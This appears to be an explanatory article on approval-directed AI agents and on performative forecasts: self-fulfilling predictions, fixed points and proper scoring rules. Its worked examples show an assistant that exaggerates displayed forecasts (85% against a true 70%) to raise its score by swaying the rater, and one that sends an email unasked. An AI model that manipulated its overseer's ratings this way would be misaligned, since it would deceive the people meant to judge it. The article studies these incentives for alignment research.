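# Self-fulfilling forecasts when an AI predicts approval of its own actions

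## Approval-directed agents and how a forecast can reach the rating it predicts

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that predicts how a human would rate each action open to it, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Because people react to forecasts, a forecast of someone's approval may help make itself true by changing what she approves of. It may also do so by determining which actions she gets to judge.

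*Approval directed agents*, the Arbital post in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the design, describes a human overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh's rating process is hypothetical, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs, and the hypothetical Hugh can have more time, more computers, a staff of assistants and even hindsight. The part of Arthur that makes the forecasts is called the approval predictor. In the easiest version, Christiano imagines a system that can assign a probability to any English sentence. For each available action, Arthur uses it to predict how good Hugh would say the action is, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the current situation and had a few hours to think.

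Christiano proposed approval-directed agents as an alternative to goal-directed agents, which pursue outcomes. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to work against its users and hide the fault. He expected an approval-directed agent to fail more mildly. If the overseer, Hugh, were apathetic and rated actions superficially, the agent, Arthur, would behave half-heartedly and people would soon notice. The design also commits its builders to less in advance, since Arthur can change his own reasoning, or even his overseer, whenever Hugh would approve of the change. In a follow-up, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano added that judging an action is a much more modest task than judging a whole future, which may span billions of years and include worlds nobody can yet imagine. To rate an action well enough, the overseer needs to know only what the AI knows.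 Suppose an AI must pick one of two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The overseer has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond given the AI's evidence, but doesn't have to know where it actually is.

Approval direction limits how well Arthur can perform. In chess, he plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the good ones. Hugh also has to rate carefully. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Hugh can avoid this by marking down the risk itself, so that the top rating goes to the best action given what Arthur knew. He can also make the penalty for a collapse much larger than the penalty for needless caution. In both cases, Arthur's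 forecast has to account for what Hugh will know when he gives the rating.

### Three questions about approval

"How would Hugh rate this?" is therefore not yet a precise question. A designer could have the approval predictor answer any of these:

- What rating will Hugh record?
- What rating would Hugh give if he reviewed the action before Arthur took it?
- What rating would Hugh give after long reflection?

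Christiano's original Arbital post has something close to each. If Arthur learns from examples and is clever enough, it ends up predicting whatever Hugh will later enter, which is the recorded rating. The version where Hugh has a few hours to think is nearest to a review before the action. The phrase "considered it at length" suggests long reflection, but Christiano was wary of very long reflection because it may change the thinker. Hugh might come to care less about the real world, or decide that he is living in a simulation. Christiano preferred something like Hugh's verdict after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions.

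An everyday case shows how the answers differ. A joiner uses an AI assistant that has access to her email. A customer writes to ask when her table will be ready. The assistant drafts a reply promising Friday, but nobody has asked it to send anything.

If the joiner saw the draft first, she would want to ring the timber yard before promising a day, and she would give "send it now" 0.4. Suppose instead that the assistant sends it, the timber arrives on time, and the customer writes back to thank her. Rating the day's emails that evening with the thank-you in front of her, she records 0.9. If she then had a quiet week to think about what she wants from an assistant, she would rate sending it 0.6, because an assistant that waits for her over every routine date is not much use, but she should at least get a copy of any promise made in her name.

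Say that leaving the email in drafts would earn 0.5 on all three questions. An assistant that forecasts review before the action leaves the email alone. One that forecasts her considered view sends it, and so does one that forecasts what she will record once it has gone. None of these predictors has made a mistake about the joiner. (Counterfactual oversight, a scheme in which a human reviews a random few decisions and the agent acts on its prediction of that review, deliberately aims at the verdict before the action.)

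But 0.9 is the right forecast of the recorded rating only if the email goes out, and the email goes out only if the forecast is high enough.

### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a forecast published with enough authority would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a prediction's causal influence on its own target "performativity". A performative forecast is therefore one that changes the probability of the outcome it predicts.

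A self-fulfilling forecast makes the outcome it predicts more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts that he illustrated it with an invented bank run, in which depositors hear that a bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money, causing it to fail. A self-defeating forecast makes the predicted outcome less likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a traffic service that predicts a clear road, which leads drivers to switch to that road and fill it.

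The driver in the jam knows afterwards that the forecast was wrong, but the depositor has watched the forecast come true and has no obvious reason to question it. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* calls such cases "errors without error signals". The article also loosens Merton's definition, which described a belief that starts out false and becomes true. On the looser definition, a forecast also counts as self-fulfilling if people's use of it produced the outcome, even if the outcome would have come about anyway by some other path.

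A response function puts all this into one object. Write p for the forecast probability and f(p) for the true probability once the forecast has had its effect. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, work through a bank run in which a newspaper publishes the forecast and readers decide whether to withdraw their savings. Their made-up response function is

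f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the newspaper publishes 30%, the formula gives a true probability of about 25%, so the forecast is too high because readers are calmer than it implied. If it publishes 75%, the true probability is about 77%, so the forecast is slightly too low. The gap between p and f(p) is the forecast's error after its own effect is included, and a forecast with no gap, where f(p) = p, is a fixed point. A higher forecast makes the outcome more likely where f slopes upwards, as with the bank, and less likely where f slopes downwards. For a rating on a scale from 0 to 1, f(p) can stand for the expected rating instead of a probability, and the rest of the analysis stays the same.

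(Usage varies. Oesterheld and colleagues apply "self-fulfilling" to any fixed point, whether or not the forecast did anything to bring the outcome about. Here the word keeps its causal sense.)

When f is flat, the forecast has no effect on its outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a distinction that the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani drew in 1954 between public predictions, which can alter events, and private ones, which have no causal power. An approval predictor fits this division awkwardly, because the agent acts on its output even if no human ever reads it. Keeping the forecast from the overseer is therefore not enough to make f flat. Her rating must also depend only on what the action is, so that she would give the same rating whether or not the agent had carried it out. If the joiner would rate this email 0.4 whatever the agent forecasts or does, then 0.4 is the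 only forecast that can be correct.

A flat response function does not guarantee a sensible rating. In his follow-up on Arbital, Christiano mentions the worry that an agent could optimise its proposals so heavily for approval that merely viewing one distorts the overseer's judgment. A draft worded to charm the joiner might earn 0.9 from her whatever the forecast. The rating would be faulty, but a forecast of 0.9 would be accurate without having influenced it.

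### Display, execution and selection

A forecast can affect the ratings in three ways. The rater may see the forecast, the agent may act on it and thereby change the rater or her evidence, or the forecast may determine which actions get rated.

The simplest way for a forecast to reach the rating is for the assistant to display it. Suppose the assistant prints "predicted approval: 0.9" beside the box where the joiner enters her rating. She is in a hurry and undecided between about 0.6 and 0.8, and the label leads her to rate the email higher. The label could also irritate her, in which case she rates the email lower and f slopes the other way. The assistant can also disclose its forecast in words, for example by writing "I thought you would want this sent". *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* describes a close parallel, in which a teacher expects a pupil to do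 well and then grades the pupil's essay charitably, although the pupil has worked exactly as before. The article contrasts this with a multiple-choice test, where the answer key leaves the marker little room to be charitable. Approval ratings leave much more room, as essay grades do.

The execution route does not require the joiner to see any forecast. It runs through the email itself. Go back to her evening session, and suppose that she rates "send it now" whether or not the assistant sent it. (Christiano's version with examples allows this: Hugh may enter a rating for any action at any time, including one Arthur did not take.) If the email is still in drafts she gives 0.4, because all she has to go on is a promise she never checked. If it went out she gives 0.9, because she has the customer's thanks. The assistant sends whenever its forecast for sending beats the 0.5 it expects for leaving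 the email alone. The response function is then a step:

- f(p) = 0.4 for any forecast below 0.5
- f(p) = 0.9 for any forecast above 0.5

An assistant that forecasts 0.4 holds the email back, one that forecasts 0.9 sends it, and both are right, although the joiner's character and the facts about the timber are the same in both cases. Christiano saw this dependence and noted it in the passage where he says that Arthur will make no effort to manipulate Hugh's judgments. He adds in brackets that Arthur's forecasts rest on predictions about Arthur himself, because what Hugh does later depends on what Arthur does now.

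In that example the email changed the evidence, but it could also change the rater. After a month in which the promised dates were kept, the joiner may simply have grown used to an assistant that writes to customers unasked, and her rating of an unsent draft may have drifted from 0.4 to 0.7.

In 1968 Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at an elementary school that a test had identified certain children, about a fifth of the pupils, as about to "bloom". They had actually chosen the children at random. Eight months later those children showed larger gains on an IQ test than the others. The proposed explanation is that the teachers treated them differently, in manner, assignments and feedback. If so, the forecast worked by changing the children, whereas the charitable marker changes only the grade.

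Selection can operate even when both conditions for a flat response function hold, so that the joiner sees no forecasts and her rating of each email depends only on the email. The forecasts still determine which emails the assistant sends and, if she rates only those, which ratings exist. Suppose the assistant predicts that replies to customers will collect most of this month's approvals. It then sends almost nothing but replies to customers, and those replies receive most of the approvals. Predictive policing has the same structure. A system predicts a crime hotspot, the department sends extra patrols there, and the officers record more crime, although the residents may be behaving as they did before.

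For a single email, selection instead leaves the forecast untested. If the assistant predicts a rating of 0.2 for an email chasing a late supplier, it never sends one. The joiner therefore never rates such an email, and the forecast stays at 0.2 even if she would have been delighted.

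## When a forecast stays true after people have reacted to it

Morgenstern's objection to public forecasts got its first formal reply in 1954. Merton had already published the most famous example of a self-fulfilling forecast, a fictional bank run, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He contrasted it with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on the comet's orbit. He added that whoever spread the rumour of insolvency can cite the bank's collapse as proof, although the bank was sound and would have survived for years without the rumour. In a footnote he named the self-defeating forecast the "suicidal prophecy", but he did not pursue the idea.

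The people who spread the rumour in Merton's story don't account for their own influence. A forecaster who knew how people would react could account for it, and might find a forecast that stayed true after they reacted.

### The answer of 1954

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani looked for a commodity price forecast that would stay true after suppliers reacted to it. The price depends on what suppliers expect, which depends on the published forecast. In the same year, Herbert Simon looked for such a forecast in elections, where a published forecast can win votes for the leader (a bandwagon effect) or for the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect).

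Suppose a pollster knows that a candidate would get 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that she will lose 0.4 points to sympathy for her opponent for every point by which the published figure exceeds 50%. If he publishes 55%, she gets 53%, so publishing the forecast has made it false. If he publishes 53%, she gets 53.8%. If he publishes 53.6%, she gets 53.6%, so that is the correct public forecast, even though 55% was correct as long as he kept it private.

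Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a forecast like 53.6%, which stays true after people react to it, exists whenever the outcome is bounded and the response function f is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the argument as a drawing of a square, with the forecast p along the bottom edge and the resulting probability f(p) up the side, both running from 0 to 1. Every point on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right represents a correct forecast, because there f(p) = p.

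The graph of f stays inside the square, so it starts on or above the diagonal, which is at 0 on the left edge, and ends on or below it, since the diagonal is at 1 on the right edge. Because f is continuous, its graph has no breaks and must touch the diagonal somewhere. In symbols, f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so it must equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1.

For a single forecast, this follows from the intermediate value theorem in school calculus. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the result to many quantities at once, such as the probabilities a forecaster publishes for a dozen events that may all affect one another.

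The proof doesn't show how to find the correct forecast. The pollster could calculate his 53.6% only because he knew the figure of 0.4. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) objects that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast, and so may never find the correct one. Grunberg and Modigliani were more optimistic. They concluded that the main difficulties in forecasting social events are those of private prediction, which any forecaster faces even when no one else hears the forecast.

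### When there is only one correct forecast

Continuity ensures at least one crossing, and there is exactly one if f is also shallow enough. The Lipschitz constant of f measures its steepness. It is the largest factor by which f can stretch the gap between two forecasts. On a smooth graph, it is the steepest slope, uphill or downhill.

Suppose that the constant is below 1 and that 0.3 and 0.7 are nevertheless both correct forecasts. Then f(0.3) = 0.3 and f(0.7) = 0.7, so a change of 0.4 in the forecast has changed the outcome by 0.4. With a constant below 1, the outcome should have changed by less than that. The same contradiction arises for any other pair, so there can't be two correct forecasts. This is the uniqueness part of Banach's fixed-point theorem, which Oesterheld and colleagues apply to forecasts. (The theorem also gives a way to reach the fixed point, by repeatedly publishing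 the outcome that the last forecast produced.)

For the joiner with the email assistant, a constant below 1 means that raising the displayed forecast by ten points changes her approval by less than ten points. For example, if her response were f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p, the only correct forecast would be 0.6.

The graph of f also crosses the diagonal just once if it slopes downwards throughout, however steeply, because the diagonal rises. Several correct forecasts are possible only if people follow the forecast closely enough that, somewhere between two crossings, a one-point rise in the forecast raises the outcome by at least a point.

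Palacio-Vera arrives at a similar division by modelling individuals. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers looking for an empty road, while "trackers" do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run. Everyone revises their expectations after a forecast error. When there are enough hermits, the group has a single stable equilibrium. In that case, if a correct private forecast is possible, so is a correct public one, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people will believe it.

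When everyone is a tracker, the outcome depends on what people expect. A public forecast that everyone believes can be correct even if no correct private forecast was possible, and the forecaster's main obstacle is credibility. Raters on a panel would presumably behave like trackers if each tried to give the same rating as the others.

### A rater who does the opposite

The drawing fails if the pencil leaves the paper. Suppose the assistant displays the chance that the joiner will approve a draft, and she then presses "approve" or "reject". She is contrary, and approves only when the display puts approval below 50%:

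- f(p) = 1 for any forecast below 0.5
- f(p) = 0 for any forecast of 0.5 or more

She is certain to approve if the assistant displays 20% and certain to reject if it displays 80%. The graph jumps across the diagonal at 0.5, so no forecast is correct, including 50%.

Some jumps still leave a correct forecast. When sending an email changed the joiner's evidence about it, her expected rating jumped from 0.4 to 0.9, and both were correct forecasts. A graph that only jumps upwards must still meet the diagonal, because it starts on or above the line, ends on or below it, and can't pass below it without crossing it. Only a downward jump, where a slightly higher forecast of approval abruptly produces less approval, can leave no correct forecast.

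Critics of the 1954 result doubted that it applied to choices. In a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, Barrow wrote that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". A joiner choosing between two buttons seems to be such a system. If the forecast settles with certainty which button she presses, f can take only the values 0 and 1, and Barrow's objection holds.

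The objection is weaker if f stands for her probability of approving. Perhaps her threshold varies with her mood and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 49% and 51%. Her chance of approving then drops steeply but continuously from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises from 49% to 51%, and a forecast of 50% is correct. The forum post *Fixed points and free will* reasons in the same way about an agent that reads the probabilities of its own next actions and then chooses at random. If the agent's choice probabilities vary continuously with the numbers it reads, some set of numbers will be right. The post concedes that this result depends entirely on the assumption of continuity.

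*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* argues that the hard part of the proof is sociological. That seems right at least for continuity, because whether a rater's reactions are continuous is a fact about the rater that topology can't establish.

Even where continuity holds, it may not help the forecaster much. With the moody joiner, a forecast of 49.2% produces approval 90% of the time, so missing the fixed point by less than one percentage point makes the forecast wrong by about forty. A panel whose members have different thresholds is easier to forecast, because its approval rate can change gradually with the forecast even though each member's response jumps. If each member is as contrary as the joiner but their thresholds are spread evenly between 30% and 70%, a forecast of 49% leads 52.5% of them to approve, so the forecast is wrong by only 3.5 points.

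Economists also found failures in less contrived settings. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, continued Grunberg and Modigliani's work with a general model of exchange under uncertainty. In that model, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast uses a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that in most cases where a public forecast defeats itself, at least one correct forecast exists in principle.

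### Three correct forecasts for the same email

A forecaster can also have more than one correct forecast to choose from. Oesterheld and colleagues built their bank-run formula, f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), so that the last term is zero, and f(p) = p, when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. The formula also works for a rater if p is the chance of approval that the assistant displays next to a draft and f(p) is the chance that the joiner approves the draft after seeing that forecast.

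| Forecast on display | Chance that she approves |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 50% | 47.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 77.2% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

When the display shows a 10% chance of approval, the joiner searches each draft for faults and approves one in ten. At 60% she reads with moderate care and approves six in ten, and at 90% she skims and approves nine in ten. The drafts are equally good in all three cases, and the assistant's forecast matches her approval rate each time.

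The graph of f can cross the diagonal three times because the joiner follows the display closely. The graph is steeper than the diagonal between forecasts of 30% and about 77%, and at its steepest, a one-point rise in the forecast raises approval by about 1.25 points.

Because the rater is so suggestible, almost any forecast is close to correct, even if it isn't a fixed point. Forecasts between 10% and 100% are wrong by at most 5.4 points, and those between 60% and 90% by at most about 2.2 points. An auditor would need well over a thousand ratings to distinguish a 2.2-point error from chance.

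Her unprompted opinion doesn't settle the matter either. If she would approve 70% of these drafts without seeing a forecast, then 70% is correct as a private forecast. But once the assistant displays it, her approval rises to about 72%. The nearest forecasts that stay correct when displayed are 60% and 90%.

Oesterheld and colleagues nevertheless treat fixed points as their standard of honesty. If nothing limits the gap between the reported probability p and the true probability f(p), nobody could base a decision on the report. At a fixed point the two are equal, so the reader can rely on the number. But they don't think accuracy is enough. They would also want a forecaster to choose good fixed points over bad ones or, ideally, not to think about its influence on the world at all. As a precaution, they suggest limiting the use of forecasters that report fixed points to cases with a single,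 desirable fixed point.

The display with three fixed points fails that test. An assistant that sends whatever it expects the joiner to approve would hold the drafts back if it forecast 10% and send them if it forecast 90%. Both forecasts would be accurate, and which outcome she gets would depend on how the assistant's designers score and train it.

### Accurate forecasts without continuity

The 1954 proof assumed that f was continuous, and a forecaster had to know f to apply it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, ICML 2025) drops both requirements. It proves that a forecaster can always learn, with a practical amount of data and computation, to make predictions that are accurate in a particular sense, however people react to them.

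The sense is multicalibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the drafts it gives a 70% chance of approval, the joiner approves 70%. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within groups of cases, such as emails to suppliers or emails sent on a Friday. Perdomo states the condition with a collection C of tests. Each test c is a function of the case's features x and the forecast p, and y is the outcome (1 for approval, 0 for rejection). The forecaster passes if

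|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c in C,

where E is the average over the cases, with the outcomes that the forecasts themselves helped to produce. If C contains only the constant test c = 1, the condition says that the average forecast matches the average outcome, which according to Perdomo is the guarantee that the 1954 papers considered. A larger collection demands more. For yes-or-no outcomes there is an equivalent way to put it: no test in a corresponding collection can tell the real outcomes from ones drawn at random using the forecast probabilities.

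The method starts from a seemingly harder game in which, each round, the forecaster commits to a forecast and an opponent who has seen it chooses the outcome. Existing algorithms keep their accumulated errors small on every test in C, whatever the opponent does. A joiner who reacts to forecasts in a fixed but unknown way is one possible opponent, and usually an easy one.

Perdomo's worked example uses an algorithm called K29, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published in 2005. It keeps a record of every past error, y − p. When a new draft arrives, K29 computes a weighted sum of these errors for each forecast it could give. In the simplest settings, the weights are larger for past cases that resemble the new draft and had similar forecasts. If the sum is positive at a forecast of 1, earlier forecasts of this kind were too low, and K29 gives 1. If the sum is negative at a forecast of 0, it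 gives 0. Otherwise it searches for a forecast that makes the sum zero, and gives that one. The opponent's next choice then can't push the accumulated error further in the direction it was already going.

The search succeeds for the same reason as Simon's pencil argument. The weighted sum is positive at one end of the scale, negative at the other, and continuous in between, so it is 0 somewhere. But here the designers can choose a continuous weighting formula for the algorithm, so they don't need to assume anything about the rater.

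After n rounds, Perdomo keeps all n forecasting rules the algorithm used. For each new case, the finished predictor picks one at random and gives its forecast. With high probability, the error on every test shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many ratings halve it. No method can improve on that rate in general, even for forecasts that have no influence. Most earlier methods for finding stable predictors assumed that people respond smoothly, which excludes common arrangements such as a school that gives extra attention to every pupil whose predicted chance of success falls below a cut-off.

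The random choice lets the forecaster cope with the contrary joiner. Suppose it tosses a coin for each draft and displays either 49.9% or 50%. She approves all the drafts marked 49.9% and rejects all those marked 50%, so overall she approves about half, as forecast. Each forecast is still off by about fifty points, and anyone who noticed the pattern could predict her answer perfectly from the display. The K29 guarantee allows this because its tests must vary continuously with the forecast, and a continuous test gives nearly the same result at 49.9% and 50%.

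Applying the theorem to an approval predictor requires two further assumptions. First, Perdomo's forecaster must see an outcome after every forecast. It does for displayed forecasts if the joiner rates every draft, but not if a low forecast stops an email from being written, because she then never rates it. Second, she must keep reacting to a given forecast as she did during the n rounds. If a month of kept promises has made her more lenient, the finished predictor may no longer be calibrated. An algorithm that was still running and collecting ratings would keep its guarantee, which holds even if her reactions change.

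Perdomo calls the resulting predictions "often undesirable", and gives an example in which the response to a forecast jumps at a threshold. Applied to the joiner, the example has her approve drafts one percentage point more often than the display predicts when it shows 50% or less, and one point less often when it shows more than 50%, so no single forecast is correct. Randomly mixing forecasts of 50% and slightly above 50% can come arbitrarily close to passing every continuous test. But the average squared error is about 0.25, the same as from forecasting 50% for every draft, and close to the worst possible here. If the assistant always displayed 0%, she would approve 1% of the drafts, and the average squared error would be 0.01. The error would be the same if it always displayed 100%, because she would approve 99%.

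Checking the ratings wouldn't reveal that the forecasts had influenced them. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, Perdomo proves that a predictor which is multicalibrated on suitable tests is performatively stable, meaning that no rule in the comparison class would have scored better on the outcomes its own predictions produced. The data don't include the different outcomes that another rule would have produced. Perdomo remarks that someone looking at the data might conclude that the forecaster was simply very good and had no influence.

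He objects that the old standard of accuracy ignores how much accuracy a forecaster can gain by steering people towards outcomes that are easier to predict. He judges forecasts by predictive error alone and leaves open what else they should be for. In approval prediction, such steering can make a forecast less useful. Displaying 0% or 100% gives the lowest error because it makes the joiner reject or approve nearly every draft, whatever its content. If she wants the ratings to record her own judgment of the drafts, those are the two forecasts she should least want to see.

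## What a forecaster gains by being scored for accuracy

When several forecasts would each be accurate for the same joiner, an assistant that tries to score well has reason to prefer some over others, and it may score even better with an inaccurate forecast.

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster expects no report to score higher than the one that matches her beliefs, and strictly proper if she expects every other report to score lower.

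Some natural scoring rules reward a forecaster for misreporting its belief. Suppose the assistant reports a probability p that the joiner will approve a draft, and scores p if she approves it and 1 − p if she rejects it. If it believes she will approve with probability 0.7, its expected score is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p. That is highest at p = 1, so the assistant would report 100% instead of 70%.

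The quadratic rule removes the temptation by squaring the error. In the form that Oesterheld and colleagues use, the assistant earns

- 1 − 2(1 − p)² if she approves
- 1 − 2p² if she rejects

A forecast of 100% scores 1 if she approves and −1 if she rejects, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 either way. If the assistant's belief is fixed at 70%, its expected score is 0.58 for reporting 70%, 0.56 for reporting 60% and 0.535 for reporting 85%. The logarithmic rule, also strictly proper, gives a forecast p a score of ln p if she approves and ln(1 − p) if she rejects, so a forecaster who rules out something that then happens scores negative infinity. Developers train large language models with the negative of this score, called cross-entropy loss.

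According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy published a general description of the proper scoring rules for finitely many outcomes in 1956. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that one of McCarthy's stated assumptions was that the forecaster can't influence the event. The joiner's assistant violates this assumption whenever the joiner reads the display and reacts.

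### Optimal and stable forecasts

S(p, q) is the expected score of a forecast p when the true probability is q. This probability is constant unless the forecast influences the outcome, in which case q = f(p) and "the best forecast" can mean two things.

A forecast p is performatively optimal if it maximises S(p, f(p)), which accounts for how each forecast changes the true probability. A forecast p\* is performatively stable if p = p\* maximises S(p, f(p\*)), where the true probability stays fixed at the value p\* produced. Under a strictly proper rule, the best forecast when the true probability is f(p\*) is f(p\*) itself, so p\* is stable exactly when f(p\*) = p\*. A stable forecast is therefore a fixed point, which is what Oesterheld and colleagues mean by an honest forecast.

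Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, writing with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic in 2020, introduced both definitions for machine-learning models in general. They showed that the two can differ with the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. (Some training procedures settle on stable forecasts, as Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, argue. A forecaster that maximises its expected score, influence included, looks for the optimal one.)

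### An 85% forecast of a 74.5% chance

The coin example, with suitable numbers, also describes a mildly suggestible joiner. Let her chance of approving a draft be

f(p) = 0.7 + 0.3(p − 0.7).

Raising the displayed forecast by ten points raises the chance that she approves by three points. The only honest forecast is 70%. Below are the assistant's expected scores under the quadratic rule for that forecast and some higher ones.

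| Forecast | True chance of approval | Squared gap between them | Uncertainty left in the outcome | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.580 |
| 75% | 71.5% | 0.001 | 0.204 | 0.590 |
| 80% | 73% | 0.005 | 0.197 | 0.596 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 0.011 | 0.190 | 0.598 |
| 90% | 76% | 0.020 | 0.182 | 0.596 |
| 100% | 79% | 0.044 | 0.166 | 0.580 |

The best-scoring forecast is 85%, although the assistant knows the joiner will then approve only 74.5% of such drafts. Even a forecast of 100% scores as well as the honest 70%, though she rejects about a fifth of the drafts given that forecast.

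The two middle columns come from a standard decomposition, which Boeken and colleagues use to identify the source of the problem. If q is the true probability, the expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and the quadratic score is 1 minus twice that sum. The first term measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the outcome is. If the forecaster had no influence, the second term would be the same for every forecast. At 85%, the assistant accepts an error of 0.011 in the first term to reduce the second by 0.020.

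To find the optimum without a table, suppose that the assistant raises its forecast from p by a small amount d. If the joiner's chance of approving stayed at f(p), the expected score would change by 4(f(p) − p)d. But her chance also rises by 0.3d. The assistant earns 4(p − 0.5) more when she approves than when she rejects, so the extra approvals add 0.3 × 4(p − 0.5)d. At the best forecast the two effects cancel, which gives

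p − f(p) = 0.3(p − 0.5).

Putting in f(p) = 0.49 + 0.3p and solving gives p = 0.85.

At the honest forecast of 70%, the first effect is zero, because a tiny exaggeration barely reduces accuracy. The second effect is positive, because exaggerating slightly makes the joiner more likely to approve, and the assistant scores 0.82 if she approves but only 0.02 if she rejects. Exaggerating more keeps raising the assistant's expected score until the further loss of accuracy cancels the gain from making approval more likely.

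*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the forum post that Oesterheld and colleagues developed into their paper, explains the same thing with a betting market. A trader who thinks an outcome is likely buys securities that pay $1 if it happens. Once she holds many of them, she will buy a few more at a loss if the purchase makes the outcome likelier and so raises the value of the ones she already holds, so others can no longer infer what she believes from the price at which she stops buying.

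If the joiner would approve fewer than half the drafts, the assistant gains from rejections instead, so it displays a forecast that is too low. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) derives this pattern from a formula for the best-scoring forecast, which also covers other degrees of influence. If each ten points of forecast moved the joiner by one point instead of three, the best forecast would be 72.5% and the true chance 70.25%. If they moved her by 3.75 points, the best forecast would already be 100%, with a true chance of about 81%.

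The forecaster gains from a predictable outcome, and a confident forecast doesn't always produce one. Chan also considers people who react against confidence, such as voters who stay at home because their candidate's victory looks certain. For a rater who starts with a 70% chance of approving, Chan's formula becomes f(p) = 0.7 − 0.8(p − 0.5)², so any forecast far from 50% makes her less predictable. The honest forecast is then about 67.5%. The best-scoring forecast is about 64.8%, which is too low, since it leaves her true chance of approving at about 68.3%. The assistant understates its confidence because a higher forecast would make her less predictable.

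### How often honesty loses

Nothing in the argument depends on the numbers 0.7 and 0.3, or on the quadratic rule. Write g(p) for the forecaster's stake, which is how much more it earns if the joiner approves than if she rejects. Write g′(p) for the rate at which the stake grows with the forecast, and f′(p) for the slope of the response function. If the best-scoring forecast lies strictly between 0 and 100%, then

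p − f(p) = f′(p) g(p) / g′(p).

The error vanishes only if f′(p) = 0, meaning the forecast has no influence at the margin, or g(p) = 0, meaning the forecaster has no stake. Under a strictly proper rule the stake always rises with the forecast, so it can be zero at no more than one forecast, which is 50% for the quadratic and logarithmic rules.

An honest forecast therefore gets the best score only by coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues drew f at random from a family of smooth functions in which no particular value or slope has a positive probability, and showed that, with probability 1, no honest forecast strictly between 0 and 100% is optimal. They also proved that a dishonest forecast can score higher even when the response is dampened, meaning that f has a Lipschitz constant below 1. For every strictly proper scoring rule and every honest forecast strictly between 0 and 100%, there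 is such an f that has this forecast as its only fixed point but gives a different forecast a higher score.

"Almost never" applies to functions drawn at random in that way. Flat functions have zero probability under such a draw, but designers can influence f and try to make it flat.

For any number of outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues bound the error of the best-scoring forecast by

slope of f × size of the stake / curvature of the rule.

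The slope is how much a small change in the forecast changes the true probabilities. The stake is how much the forecaster's score depends on which outcome occurs. The curvature is how sharply the scoring rule penalizes small misreports. With two outcomes, the curvature is g′(p), and misreporting a probability by a small amount d lowers the expected score by about g′(p)d²/2.

For two outcomes, if L is the Lipschitz constant of f, the forecast's error is at most L/2 under the quadratic rule and about 0.22L under the logarithmic rule. In the worked case, L = 0.3, so these limits are 15 and just under 7 percentage points. Under the logarithmic rule, the assistant would forecast about 79.5% when the true chance is about 72.8%. This error is smaller than the one under the quadratic rule but close to the logarithmic rule's limit.

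When L is below 1, the best-scoring forecast differs from the honest one by at most the bound divided by 1 − L. Here the error of 0.105 divided by 0.7 gives 0.15, exactly the distance from 85% to 70%.

Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with straight-line response functions and found that the worst cases reach the bound for slopes up to 0.5. Steeper responses produce smaller errors, because the forecast can't go above 100% and the true probability follows it closely. With a slope of 0.8, the joiner who starts from an honest 70% would see a forecast of 100% and approve 94% of the drafts. The forecast would be only 6 points too high, but it would have raised her approval rate by 24 points.

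### Making the error small for a yes/no forecast

The error depends on the stake divided by the curvature, so a designer might look for a rule that makes this ratio tiny. For two outcomes, one such rule sets the stake to g(p) = e^(Kp), where K is a number the designer chooses. The stake's rate of growth is then K times the stake at every forecast, so the error can't exceed L/K.

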